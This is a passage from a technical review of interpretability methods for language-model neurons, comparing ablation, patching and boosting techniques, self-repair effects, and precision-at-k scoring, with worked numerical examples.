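In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) separate these two effects of ablation, lost information and added noise. They propose peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value, found by sorting its activations into narrow bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest one. The mean, by contrast, can be a value the neuron never takes. If a neuron is at 0 on 90% of tokens and at 5 on the rest, its mean is 0.5, while its peak is 0.

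They tested the methods by ablating random selections of neurons in four models. With half of the neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Resampling reduced it to between 18% and 27%, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, so this result is little evidence of how resampling from ordinary text would perform. The order was the same in OPT 1.3B, though the differences between mean and zero ablation were within the margin of error. In an image model, peak, mean and zero ablation did not differ significantly, and in RoBERTa, with 90% of the neurons ablated, zero ablation did better than peak ablation.

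These neurons were coordinates inside the attention layers. Pochinkov's team avoided MLP neurons because their activation function is biased towards positive values, which makes the analysis harder. The team also ablated at least a tenth of the neurons at a time, so small errors could add up. The choice between two nearby constants should matter much less when ablating a single neuron.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) search for the constant that gives the lowest loss when it replaces a neuron's value, where loss measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answer. Any constant removes all the information that the neuron carries about the prompt, so if one constant raises the loss more than another, the excess must come from passing false information to the rest of the model, which they call spoofing. Some spoofing may remain even with the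 best constant, because every possible value might pass on something false.

No fixed value is best in every case. In image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting neurons to zero did much less damage than setting them to the mean. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that score other models' answers, reports more variable results with mean ablation and uses zero instead. The two values are sometimes nearly the same. In the study of syntactic agreement, the effects of zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero.

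Patching has the advantage of using a replacement value that the neuron actually takes on some relevant text. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) patched the 0.1% of MLP neurons that seemed most important for each of 46 tasks, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind, such as other reasoning tasks about physical objects, and by 2.5% on tasks of different kinds. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. But patching many neurons at once can produce a combination of values that never occurs in ordinary text, even when each value is normal on its own.

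### Removing one range of activations

Ablating a whole neuron removes everything it does, including functions that the description does not mention. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, restrict the intervention to the activations that go with one concept. They measure the average μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activation on texts about the concept and define the range

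[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

The program sets the activation to zero if it falls within this range and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the concept's activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, the range covers almost 99% of them.

Haider's team tested this on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a news story was about sport or business. They aimed to make the model fail on one class but still recognise the others. In Llama 3.2 3B, on a news dataset, zeroing whole neurons cut accuracy by 93.4 percentage points on the target class and 66.0 on the other classes. Zeroing only the range cut accuracy by 93.5 and 48.4 points, respectively. Zeroing whole neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 7.0 to 12.8, while zeroing ranges raised it to 8.0.

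Range ablation changes fewer values, so some reduction in side effects is unsurprising. But the effect on the target class was the same, which suggests that activations outside the range contributed little to that effect. Range ablation still lowered accuracy on the other classes by 48 points, which is a large side effect.

These "neurons" were coordinates of a layer's whole output vector, and the team ablated 30% to 50% of them at once, so the result does not show that a single MLP neuron has separate ranges for separate concepts. Zero can also fall in another concept's range. If a neuron's activation is between 2 and 4 for sport and between −1 and 1 for business, zeroing its sport activations moves them into the business range. Even so, the method suits gated neurons, whose positive and negative activations have opposite direct effects. To test a claim that the neuron promotes capitals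 when its activation is positive, a researcher can ablate only the positive activations.

### Direct and total effect, formally

Let ℓ<sub>t</sub> be the logit of token *t* in an ordinary run, and ℓ<sub>t</sub>(*v*) its logit when the researcher sets the neuron to *v* and lets the rest of the model respond. The total effect of the ablation is

TE<sub>t</sub> = ℓ<sub>t</sub>(*v*) − ℓ<sub>t</sub>

The direct effect holds all later layers, and the divisor *s* in the final normalisation, at their values from the ordinary run:

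DE<sub>t</sub> = (*v* − *a*) × (*d* · *u*<sub>t</sub>) / *s*

where *u*<sub>t</sub> is the token's unembedding vector. TE<sub>t</sub> − DE<sub>t</sub> is the part that comes from later layers and from the change in *s*.

In the last layer, a neuron's total and direct effects on the loss can differ only because of the final normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) measured both effects in GPT-2 small. It mean-ablated each neuron on 25,600 tokens of web text and recorded the absolute change in loss, first allowing the normalisation's divisor to change (the total effect) and then holding it fixed (the direct effect). For 100 random neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six "entropy neurons", the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it.

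Entropy neurons have large output vectors that point in directions the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. When these neurons activate, they increase the norm of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. The model becomes less confident, but the order of the tokens hardly changes. Projecting a neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary doesn't reveal this kind of effect.

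### Self-repair

The total effect of an ablation is often smaller than the direct effect, because later components partly make up for the loss. This is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that when whole attention layers were ablated, another layer compensated. It also reports that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the model's top candidate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied it on ordinary text in several families of models. They ablated single attention heads by resampling and defined self-repair as

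self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. The repair was usually incomplete, but sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a useful head raised the correct token's logit.

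Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation. A head that agrees with the rest of the model usually makes the residual stream longer. Without it the divisor falls from *s* to a smaller value *s*′, which enlarges all the logits that remain. Rushing and Nanda derive the formula

change in logit = (*s*/*s*′ − 1) × logit + (*s*/*s*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and *s*/*s*′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. On the tokens where a head's direct effect was highest, normalisation offset about 30% of that effect on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

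The 30% refers to one token's logit and may overstate the effect on the model's choice between tokens. If another token in the same example has a logit of 14, its logit rises to 14.28, while the correct token's falls to 14.79. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.51, and would shrink to 0.50 if the divisor stayed the same. Ahmad and colleagues measured the gap between "true" and "false" answers and attributed at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation.

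The other mechanism involves MLP neurons. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, so together they add 0.3. If a researcher removes the early component, the neuron stops subtracting, and the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's normal behaviour erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

They found self-repair in a small share of the neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the strongest repairing neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, so the strongest repairing neurons accounted for only part of the response.

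In this study, the ablated components were attention heads, and neurons compensated for their removal. The study therefore shows that neurons can hide the effect of an ablation, but not how often this happens when the ablated component is a neuron.

### A dose set by the data

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on neurons and proposed a different explanation of the repair. The earlier experiments had compared an intact model with an ablated one, which cannot distinguish a component that switches on after the ablation from one that always responds in proportion to its input. Telling them apart requires applying the same intervention at several strengths.

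To define the strength, they take a pair of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one. Let *m* be the midpoint of the neuron's two activations, and Δ its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the tested prompt. Replacing the activation with *v* then amounts to a dose of

λ(*v*) = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its ordinary value. At a dose of 0, the neuron has the same value on both prompts, and at −1 it has the value it would ordinarily have on the other prompt.

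In the Paris example, the activations were 3 and −2, so *m* is 0.5 and Δ is −5. Zero ablation gives a dose of −0.2, slightly past neutral. The random passage with activation 1 gives 0.2, patching gives −1, and mean ablation at 4 gives 1.4, which strengthens the signal. The same method can give a very different dose on another pair. With activations of 3 and 2, zero ablation would give −5. In Ahmad's data, mean ablation gave doses with magnitudes up to 5.1 on pairs where the two activations were close together. Resampling from a balanced pool had roughly equal chances of producing no change or a full swap.

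Ahmad's team applied a range of doses to the one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the total effect on true-or-false verdicts. At each dose, they measured how much 81 later neurons and comparable directions contributed to the correct verdict. A component that switches on after a loss should stay level and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed a straight line between doses of 1 and −1:

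contribution = *b* + γλ

where *b* is the contribution at a dose of 0. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81. For 52 of these it was negative, and the team call them counterweights. They work against the signal in the intact model, and this opposition shrinks as the signal does. One such neuron in Qwen2.5 7B went from a contribution of −5.7 to one of +8.7 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal.

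The apparent amount of repair then depends on the method of ablation, because each method changes what a counterweight responds to by a different amount, even though the counterweight follows the same rule. Suppose a counterweight has *b* = −0.2 and γ = −0.8, and contributes −1 in an ordinary run. In the Paris example, zero ablation would raise its contribution by 0.96, to −0.04. Resampling with the first passage would raise it by 0.64, and patching would raise it by 1.6. Mean ablation would lower it by 0.32, if the line continues that far.

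The team fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked it at ½ and −½, where it explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This supports a smooth response, though other smooth curves might fit as well. Beyond a full swap, the response levelled off. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely the first neuron's output vector matched the later component's input weights, which suggests that the two are coupled before any ablation. However, the same match predicted the later component's ordinary effect about equally well.

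The evidence covers one true-or-false task in four models, plus a small circuit in GPT-2, and Ahmad's team do not rule out components that are idle until something fails. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten attention heads one at a time, heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped doing so. Backup heads increased their contribution after a full ablation, but not when the researchers cut only the direct input from the removed heads. The suppressing heads suppressed the answer less even under that narrower cut. The backup heads' increase might therefore depend on signals that pass through other components, or on a real switch.

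### What a null result means

If ablating a neuron has no visible effect, the neuron's description may be wrong, but there are other explanations. The neuron may have been inactive at the chosen position, or the replacement value may have been close to its usual value. Other neurons may make the same contribution, as in the separate sufficient groups that Yavuz found. The score may also be insensitive. If a token's probability starts at 99.99%, lowering its logit by 2 only reduces the probability to 99.93%.

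Self-repair also makes ablation results harder to interpret, because the two accounts of it lead to different conclusions from the same measurement. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to a logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by 0.3. If a counterweight was already subtracting 0.7 before the ablation, the pair's net contribution was 0.3, and the ablation measured it correctly. If a backup component was inactive and added 0.7 only after the ablation, the neuron was responsible for the full 1 in the intact model, and the ablation understated its role.

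Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring the later component in the intact model and then applying several doses. They can also compare the direct and total effects. If both are near zero and the neuron was clearly active, the result is evidence against the claim that the neuron promotes those tokens on those prompts. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, the neuron writes what the description predicts, but the model's output on those prompts does not depend much on it.

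### A clean case in a Sudoku model

The clearest positive result comes from *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026), which studies a model that plays Sudoku, a puzzle in which each row, column and box of a 9 × 9 grid must contain every digit from 1 to 9. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer on records of 2.7 million solved puzzles. Almost all of its vocabulary is 729 tokens, one for each digit in each cell. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

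They looked for neurons that detect a "naked single", an empty cell where only one digit is still possible. For each cell, they kept every neuron in the last MLP layer whose average activation when the cell had one possible digit exceeded its highest average for any other number of possible digits by more than 3. This gave 91 neurons, one for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other 10.

The output vectors imply that each neuron should raise the logits of all nine tokens for its own cell by about the same amount, 3.00 on average, and leave other cells almost unchanged (−0.02). These neurons therefore promote a cell without choosing its digit. Earlier layers have already chosen the digit, since the correct one was ahead of the cell's other eight before the last MLP in 98.8% of cases.

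To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 new positions with two naked singles each and mean-ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The logit of the correct digit for that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other valid move rose by 0.66. Since both moves were correct on the same board, general damage to the model cannot explain why only one logit fell.

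The sizes of the changes are also plausible. If the 3.00 refers to an activation of 1, a fall in activation of about 3.8 would produce the drop of 11.4, and no later layer could offset the loss. The same fall would directly raise the other move's logit by only about 0.08, so most of its 0.66 rise probably comes from the smaller divisor in the final normalisation.

This specialised model's vocabulary suits the test unusually well. Each token names a cell, so the predicted set has exactly nine tokens, with no doubtful cases. In a general language model, a neuron for capital cities shares its vocabulary with thousands of other functions, and several later layers may respond to its removal.

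## Boosting: raising a neuron's activation

Like ablation, boosting replaces a neuron's activation *a* with another value *v*, but here *v* is meant to add more of the output vector *d* to the residual stream. Researchers set *v* in four main ways:

- Adding an offset: *v* = *a* + δ.
- Multiplying: *v* = α × *a*.
- Clamping: *v* = *c*, the same number on every prompt.
- Setting to a high quantile: *v* = *q*<sub>p</sub>, where a fraction *p* of the neuron's recorded activations are below *q*<sub>p</sub>.

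The table shows the change in activation, *v* − *a*, for a neuron whose 99th percentile is 7.

| Method | *a* = 0 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 8 | *a* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of 4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Multiplying by 2 | 0 | +3 | +8 | −2 |
| Clamping at 6 | +6 | +3 | −2 | +8 |
| 99th percentile | +7 | +4 | −1 | +9 |

An offset adds the same amount of *d* everywhere, so it preserves the differences in activation between prompts. It also works on neutral prompts, where the neuron is normally inactive.

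Multiplying has no effect on an inactive neuron, so it suits claims about text on which the neuron is already active. It makes a negative activation more negative. Doubling −2 to −4, for example, makes the neuron subtract more of *d*. Whether this counts as a boost depends on the claim. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activation of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B labeled L23/N8079-, where the minus sign means that the description covers negative activations. Doubling a negative activation of this neuron strengthens the described effect, while adding a positive offset would weaken it.

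Clamping removes all variation in the neuron's activation, so later layers no longer get information about the prompt from it. If the activation *a* was already above the clamp value *c*, clamping lowers it, as the table shows for *a* = 8. Setting the activation to the larger of *a* and *c* avoids lowering it.

Clamping a neuron to a quantile of its activations sets it to a value that depends on the text used to compute the quantile. If a neuron is active on only 0.5% of tokens, its 99th percentile over ordinary text is an inactive value, so clamping to it would not boost the neuron. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, avoided this by taking the 99th percentile from relevant text. Their models read 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and named which of five traits each one measures. To boost a trait, they used the 99th percentile over that trait's statements,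 which is close to the maximum because there are so few of them.

They set a large share of the neurons, the top 30%, in this way. For some traits, a probe of the model's internal state then indicated the target trait in more than 80% of trials. The model's answers changed less, by up to roughly 50%, and often shifted towards untargeted traits. A boost can therefore succeed by an internal measure but have a weaker or less specific effect on the output.

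### What the response curve looks like

If each unit of activation adds β to a token's logit and the other logits stay the same, the token's probability after a shift of δ is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*k* + βδ)</sup>)

where *k* is the logarithm of its starting odds. This is an S-shaped curve, but a short piece of it looks straight. Suppose the token starts at 50%. With β = 0.01, a shift of 10 raises it to 52.5% along an almost perfectly straight line. With β = 0.5, the first 5 units raise it to 92.4% and the next 5 only to 99.3%.

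Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured the curve for randomly chosen MLP neurons in seven models. They used factual questions that the model answered correctly in one token, such as the name of Japan's capital. They shifted the activation of one neuron at a time by between −10 and 10, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They calculated the absolute correlation between the shift and the change in probability.

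The relation was close to linear over the whole range, and closer for small shifts. Zhao's team counted a neuron as linear if the correlation was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. By this standard, 95% of neurons were linear in Llama 3.1 8B, 97% in Llama 2 7B and 92% in Llama 2 70B, but only 65% in Qwen2.5 7B. In every model, about half of the neurons raised the probability of the correct answer and half lowered it.

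A relation can have a high correlation even if its slope is small. Most random neurons have little effect on a given answer, so their shifts cover only a short, nearly straight piece of the S-curve. Zhao and colleagues explain the result in a similar way, with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates any smooth function by a straight line near a point. Their observations support this explanation. The relation was less linear when they made larger shifts or shifted many neurons together, and more linear in larger models, where each neuron matters less. Even when they shifted 4,096 neurons by up to 0.5 each, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was at least 0.7.

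For small shifts, the measured slope should equal the ordinary gradient, which can be calculated without any intervention. Their sizes agreed, with a correlation of 0.96, but their signs often differed. Multiplying the gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation greatly improved the match. This would happen if the experiments made negative activations more negative, although the paper describes the shifts as additions. The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding of near-linearity, but it might affect the labels "positive" and "negative".

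The curves look different for neurons chosen because they were expected to affect the output. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) studied English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 3B, treating each coordinate of an attention head's output as a neuron. For each neuron, they measured the difference between its average activation on prompts with ten worked examples and its average on prompts with none. They used gradients to estimate which neurons would raise the correct word's logit most if shifted by that difference, and sampled neurons from the top 16. They then added various multiples of the difference to the sampled neurons' activations and averaged the correct word's logit over 100 new prompts without examples.

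Boosting some of these neurons lowered the logit, although the estimate had ranked them among the most helpful. For others, the logit changed nonlinearly with the strength of the boost, and the best strength varied from neuron to neuron. The neurons also affected one another. When the team boosted two neurons from different layers, the logit was highest when their strengths differed. A single multiplier for a whole group could therefore be too strong for some neurons and too weak for others.

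### Why a promoted token can become less likely

A token's probability can fall even while a boost keeps raising its logit. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses this for steering, which adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the residual stream. Adding δ to a neuron's activation is the special case where the direction is *d*.

In their simplified model, every logit changes in a straight line as the strength increases. Let *m*<sub>t</sub> be the amount that each unit of strength adds to the logit of token *t*, and let *m̄* be the average of these amounts over the vocabulary, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. It follows from the softmax formula that

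change in *p*<sub>t</sub> per unit of strength = *p*<sub>t</sub> × (*m*<sub>t</sub> − *m̄*)

A token becomes more likely as long as its *m*<sub>t</sub> is above the average. But the boost moves probability towards the tokens with the largest *m*, which raises the average. Once the average passes *m*<sub>t</sub>, the token becomes less likely. Only the tokens with the highest *m* keep gaining probability at every strength, and those with the lowest keep losing it.

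Suppose a neuron adds 0.6 per unit to the logit of "Paris", 0.4 to "London" and nothing to the rest of the vocabulary.

| Offset | "Paris" | "London" | Both capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 36.7% | 81.1% |
| 18 | 87.8% | 12.0% | 99.8% |
| 27 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 100.0% |

The probability of "London" peaks just below an offset of 9. A researcher who tested only an offset of 27 would see it fall from 5% to 2.2% and might conclude that the neuron suppresses "London". But the combined probability of the two capitals keeps rising as the offset increases. Taimeskhanov's team prove a similar result for their model, in which the probability of the target concept as a whole always increases with strength, following an S-shaped curve.

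They tested these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. As the strength increased, the probability of most tokens they tracked rose and then fell, while that of a few kept rising. They also generated text at each strength and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The results mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down.

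The three studies are compatible. Zhao's team made modest shifts to randomly chosen neurons, so they saw short, nearly straight pieces of curves. Taimeskhanov's team used directions and strengths that changed the output greatly, so they saw the whole curve, including the fall. Differences between models explain some of the variation, as Qwen2.5 7B shows, but not the contrast with Ernst's results. Zhao's team also tested Llama 3.2 3B, and 95% of its randomly chosen MLP neurons were linear.

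The curve's shape also depends on the quantity measured. Zhao's team measured the probability of the correct token, while Ernst's team measured its logit. Softmax can bend a probability curve but not a logit curve, so the bends Ernst's team found must come from the final normalisation or the response of later layers, both of which the simplified theory leaves out. A real neuron's probability curve can combine all three effects.

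### Choosing the strength

A boost is easiest to interpret within the neuron's natural range. Researchers can find that range by recording the neuron's activation on a large sample of ordinary text and on text that fits its description. Suppose the activation is usually between 2 and 5 on the names of months and never exceeds 8. Setting it to 5 tests a value the neuron regularly reaches, and setting it to 8 tests the top of its range. Setting it to 50 tests the effect of adding its output vector at a strength far outside that range.

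The same offset can be a much larger change for one neuron than for another. Zhao's range of −10 to 10 covers most of the activations in the models they studied, but an offset of 10 is 20 times the maximum of a neuron that peaks at 0.5. The effect also depends on the length of the output vector *d*, because one unit of activation adds more to the residual stream when *d* is longer. Expressing the strength as a multiple of the neuron's typical active value makes comparisons fairer. Gur-Arieh's team instead chose activations that shifted the next-token probabilities by set amounts. This equalises the overall effect but can require activations that some neurons never reach.

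Whatever the scale, a sweep over many strengths is more informative than one setting. It shows whether the effect appears within the natural range, whether it grows steadily and where it reverses. It also leaves researchers less room to pick a favourable result. When Arora's team steered six groups of neurons on the question about Dallas, they reported the result for one factor per group, chosen from the range −4 to 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. A factor chosen from such a wide range is more likely to change the answer than one fixed in advance, so this result is weaker evidence than a full curve.

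Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest steering strength before the output clearly breaks down, and then searching below that limit for the strength that produces most of the concept without raising the loss on ordinary text too far. Signs of breakdown include a few tokens taking almost all the probability or the prompt no longer affecting the output. In their theory, the increase in loss initially grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a small boost roughly quadruples the increase.

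Researchers use steering to get the strongest usable effect, but they use a causal test to find out what the neuron does. In a test, they should therefore mark the neuron's natural activation range on the sweep and report results beyond it separately. If they need a single strength, they can choose it on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

### The capital neuron

Arora and colleagues chose L23/N8079- by tracing which neurons contributed to the answer. On the question about Dallas, 257 neurons had a large estimated contribution. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups, including one they called "say a capital". L23/N8079- had the highest estimated contribution in this group. Its automatically written description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals".

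They multiplied activations by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, over the 50 questions. This range includes both kinds of test, since a factor of 0 is zero ablation and a factor of 2 doubles the activation. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged.

On most questions, the answer switched from the capital to the state. If the description is right, this switch should occur as the neuron's activation nears 0, where the neuron contributes least. The case would then be mainly evidence that the model needs the neuron to give the capital rather than the state. It is weaker evidence of what boosting can do, because the capital was usually already the top answer and had less room to rise. Prompts on which the model would normally name the state would test boosting better.

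The sweep stays fairly close to normal use because doubling an activation is a modest change compared with clamping it at an arbitrary high value. Using 50 questions also makes the result less likely to depend on one wording. But the questions all have the same form, so they do not show whether the neuron favours capitals in other kinds of text.

### The dog and California neurons

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, found candidate neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using only the model's weights. Davies compared each gated neuron's input vector with every token's unembedding vector. A neuron became a candidate if one token matched it far better than its other top tokens did. The search covered 458,752 neurons in less than ten seconds. Neuron 1,442 in layer 26 matched "dog", along with "puppy" and words for dogs in other languages.

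Davies gave the model the prompt "My favourite animal is" and clamped this neuron at values from −500 to 500. The probability of "dog" was close to zero at strongly negative values and above 0.9 at strongly positive ones. In the chat version of the model, Davies clamped the neuron at 145, a value he calls arbitrarily high, and asked for its favourite animal. Dogs were the favourite in one of five sample answers from the unmodified model and in all five from the clamped model. One of the clamped model's answers praised a breed called "houndshounds", which suggests that the boost had begun to damage the text.

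These clamps are hard to compare with the activations in other studies, because Davies clamped only one of the two factors in the neuron's activation. Fixing the input product at *c* gives

activation = *c* × Swish(*g* · *x*)

where *g* · *x* is the gate product. With a clamp of 145, the activation is 14.5 where the Swish term is 0.1, and −14.5 where it is −0.1. The method therefore behaves partly like multiplying. It has almost no effect where the gate is nearly closed, and it can even push the neuron in opposite directions at two positions in the same sentence.

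A second neuron, in the last layer, matched "California", "Sacramento" and "LA". After "I live in", Davies raised the probability of "California" almost to 1, but only by clamping the neuron at a strongly negative value. Davies calls this curious, but it fits Gerstner and Schütze's finding that neurons in the last layers tend to write the opposite of the direction they detect. A match with the input vector shows what the neuron responds to, but if its output vector points in the opposite direction, a negative value makes it add what a positive value would remove.

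The method is also limited as a test of narrow descriptions. A search for "Dumbledore" turned up a more general neuron for "wizard". With that neuron clamped, the chat model named wizards as its favourite character, but not Dumbledore. But "Sherlock Holmes" had its own dominant neuron, and clamping it made the model talk about him every time.

The dog and California curves each come from one prompt, and Davies reports no comparison with other neurons clamped at the same values. The results show that forcing one neuron to an extreme value can greatly change the model's output, but not how much the dog neuron normally contributes when the model writes about dogs.

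### Single offsets in TopK models

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models designed to make single coordinates easier to interpret. In all but the last two layers, the model keeps the 64 largest values in its hidden state and sets the others to zero. The paper's "neurons" are coordinates of this hidden state (the residual stream), not MLP neurons. An ordinary model does not treat these coordinates differently from other directions in the hidden state, but here the cut-off acts on each coordinate separately.

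Takahashi's team looked for coordinates that were active on closely related tokens and labelled them by hand. They added a constant offset to one coordinate at every position and had the model continue "Once upon a time,". Offsets between 5 and 30 had the strongest effects. Boosting a "history" coordinate produced a passage about Greeks and Romans, and boosting a "science" coordinate produced a story about scientists. Boosting the "number" coordinate produced little except number words and the word "from".

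In the last result, almost every word fitted the label, but the model was no longer producing sentences, so the text needs to be checked as well as the promoted words. The "work" example is less convincing because the passage is mostly about a power plant and a huge engine. Takahashi and colleagues print one passage per coordinate and give no success rate, so these are illustrations of what an offset can do. They are also weak evidence about neurons in ordinary models because the architecture is unusual.

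### Why boosting and ablation can disagree

Redundancy is one reason that ablating and boosting a neuron can give different results. Suppose five neurons each add 1 to the logit of "Paris", which leads the next token by 3. Zeroing one of them reduces the lead to 2, so the top answer stays the same. On another prompt, the five are inactive and "Paris" trails the top token by 3. Setting one of them to five times its usual value adds 5, which puts "Paris" ahead by 2. Self-repair can further reduce the effect of the ablation.

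A boost can also have a smaller effect than an ablation. If "Paris" already has a probability of 99%, a boost can raise it by at most one percentage point, while an ablation can lower it much further. Comparisons of the two tests should therefore use logits as well as probabilities, and prompts where the probability has room to both rise and fall.

Very strong boosts have effects that the neuron does not have in normal use. For example, a boost can double the divisor in the final normalisation. This halves the direct contributions of all the other components, so if the rest of the prompt gave one token a lead of 10 in the logits, that lead shrinks to 5. Part of the change in the output then comes from weakening the context, and any sufficiently large vector would have the same effect.

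Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the strength of an added direction grows without limit, the logits approach the unembedding of the normalised direction, whatever the prompt. For a neuron, this is the vocabulary projection of *d*, or of −*d* for a negative boost. The result holds even for early neurons, because each later layer normalises its input and can add only a limited amount.

A boosting test is circular if researchers take the predicted tokens from the top of a neuron's vocabulary projection and then boost the neuron so hard that those tokens are bound to come out on top. The result would be the same for a neuron that contributes nothing to the model's ordinary predictions. A boost within the neuron's natural activation range does not guarantee this result, because the outcome also depends on everything else in the residual stream.

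A neuron's measured effect can depend heavily on how far its activation is changed. The LessWrong post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports a small experiment with Gemma 2 2B in which one neuron increased the model's preference for continuing with a specific name over a generic word by about 0.1 to 0.15 logits, but only within a narrow band of activations. Ablating the neuron sharply reduced this margin, and so did large pushes in either direction. A researcher would therefore conclude from the ablation alone that the neuron promotes names, but from a large boost alone that it suppresses them. The work took about 20 hours and the post calls it exploratory, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

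When ablation and a strong boost disagree, small changes around the neuron's ordinary value can help explain why. If the response is nearly linear there, raising the activation by 1 and lowering it by 1 should change a logit by similar amounts in opposite directions. If that happens, the disagreement likely comes from the size of the original interventions. If it doesn't, the neuron is close to a bend in its response curve, and no single slope describes its effect on that prompt.

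## Precision at k and category precision

After a boost or an ablation, the model computes a new logit for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. One way to compare these logits with a prediction is to sort the tokens and look at the top of the list. Precision at k, a score borrowed from search engine research, is the share of the first k tokens that belong to the predicted token set. Category precision is the share of those k tokens that belong to the predicted category, including members not named beforehand.

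"Category precision" has no settled definition. Researchers compute much the same fraction under names such as "token relevance" and "coverage", and some don't rank tokens. Yavuz, for example, scored the difference between the logits of two answers.

### The two rankings

Write *P* for the set of named tokens and *C* for the category. Then

precision at k = (number of the first k tokens that are in *P*) / k

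category precision at k = (number of the first k tokens that are in *C*) / k

Both scores depend on how the tokens are ordered. The final ranking sorts them by their logits after the intervention, ℓ<sub>t</sub>(*v*), which gives the same order as sorting by probability. The change ranking sorts them by how much the intervention changed their logits, which is the total effect defined earlier, ℓ<sub>t</sub>(*v*) − ℓ<sub>t</sub>.

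If researchers boost a neuron that should promote certain tokens, they rank tokens by change, starting with the largest increases. If they ablate it, the predicted tokens should fall, so the ranking starts with the largest decreases, and precision at k is the share of predicted tokens among the k that fall most. For a neuron that should suppress tokens, both rankings are reversed.

On a single prompt, sorting tokens by the change in log-probability gives the same order as sorting by the change in logit, because the two changes differ by the same amount for every token. Sorting by the change in probability favours tokens that were already fairly likely, so it gives a different order.

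Rounding can create exact ties between logits. Yavuz notes that these are frequent in bfloat16, a compact number format, and did not count a tie as a change of answer. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so a logit of 12 may not change when a neuron adds 0.02 to it. A weak neuron's ranking of tokens by logit change could then contain thousands of tied tokens in arbitrary order. Computing the logits in a more precise format mostly avoids this.

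### A worked example

Suppose a neuron is described as promoting the names of months. The researchers name two tokens in advance, "March" and "April", and also predict the category of months. The vocabulary in this invented example has only eight tokens.

| Token | Logit before | Change | Logit after | Place in final ranking | Place in change ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | tied last |
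| a | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | tied last |
| March | 2 | +2.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |
| his | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | tied last |
| May | 3 | +0.8 | 3.8 | 5 | 5 |
| April | 1 | +2.4 | 3.4 | 6 | 2 |
| Paris | 1 | +1.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 4 |
| June | 0 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 8 | 3 |

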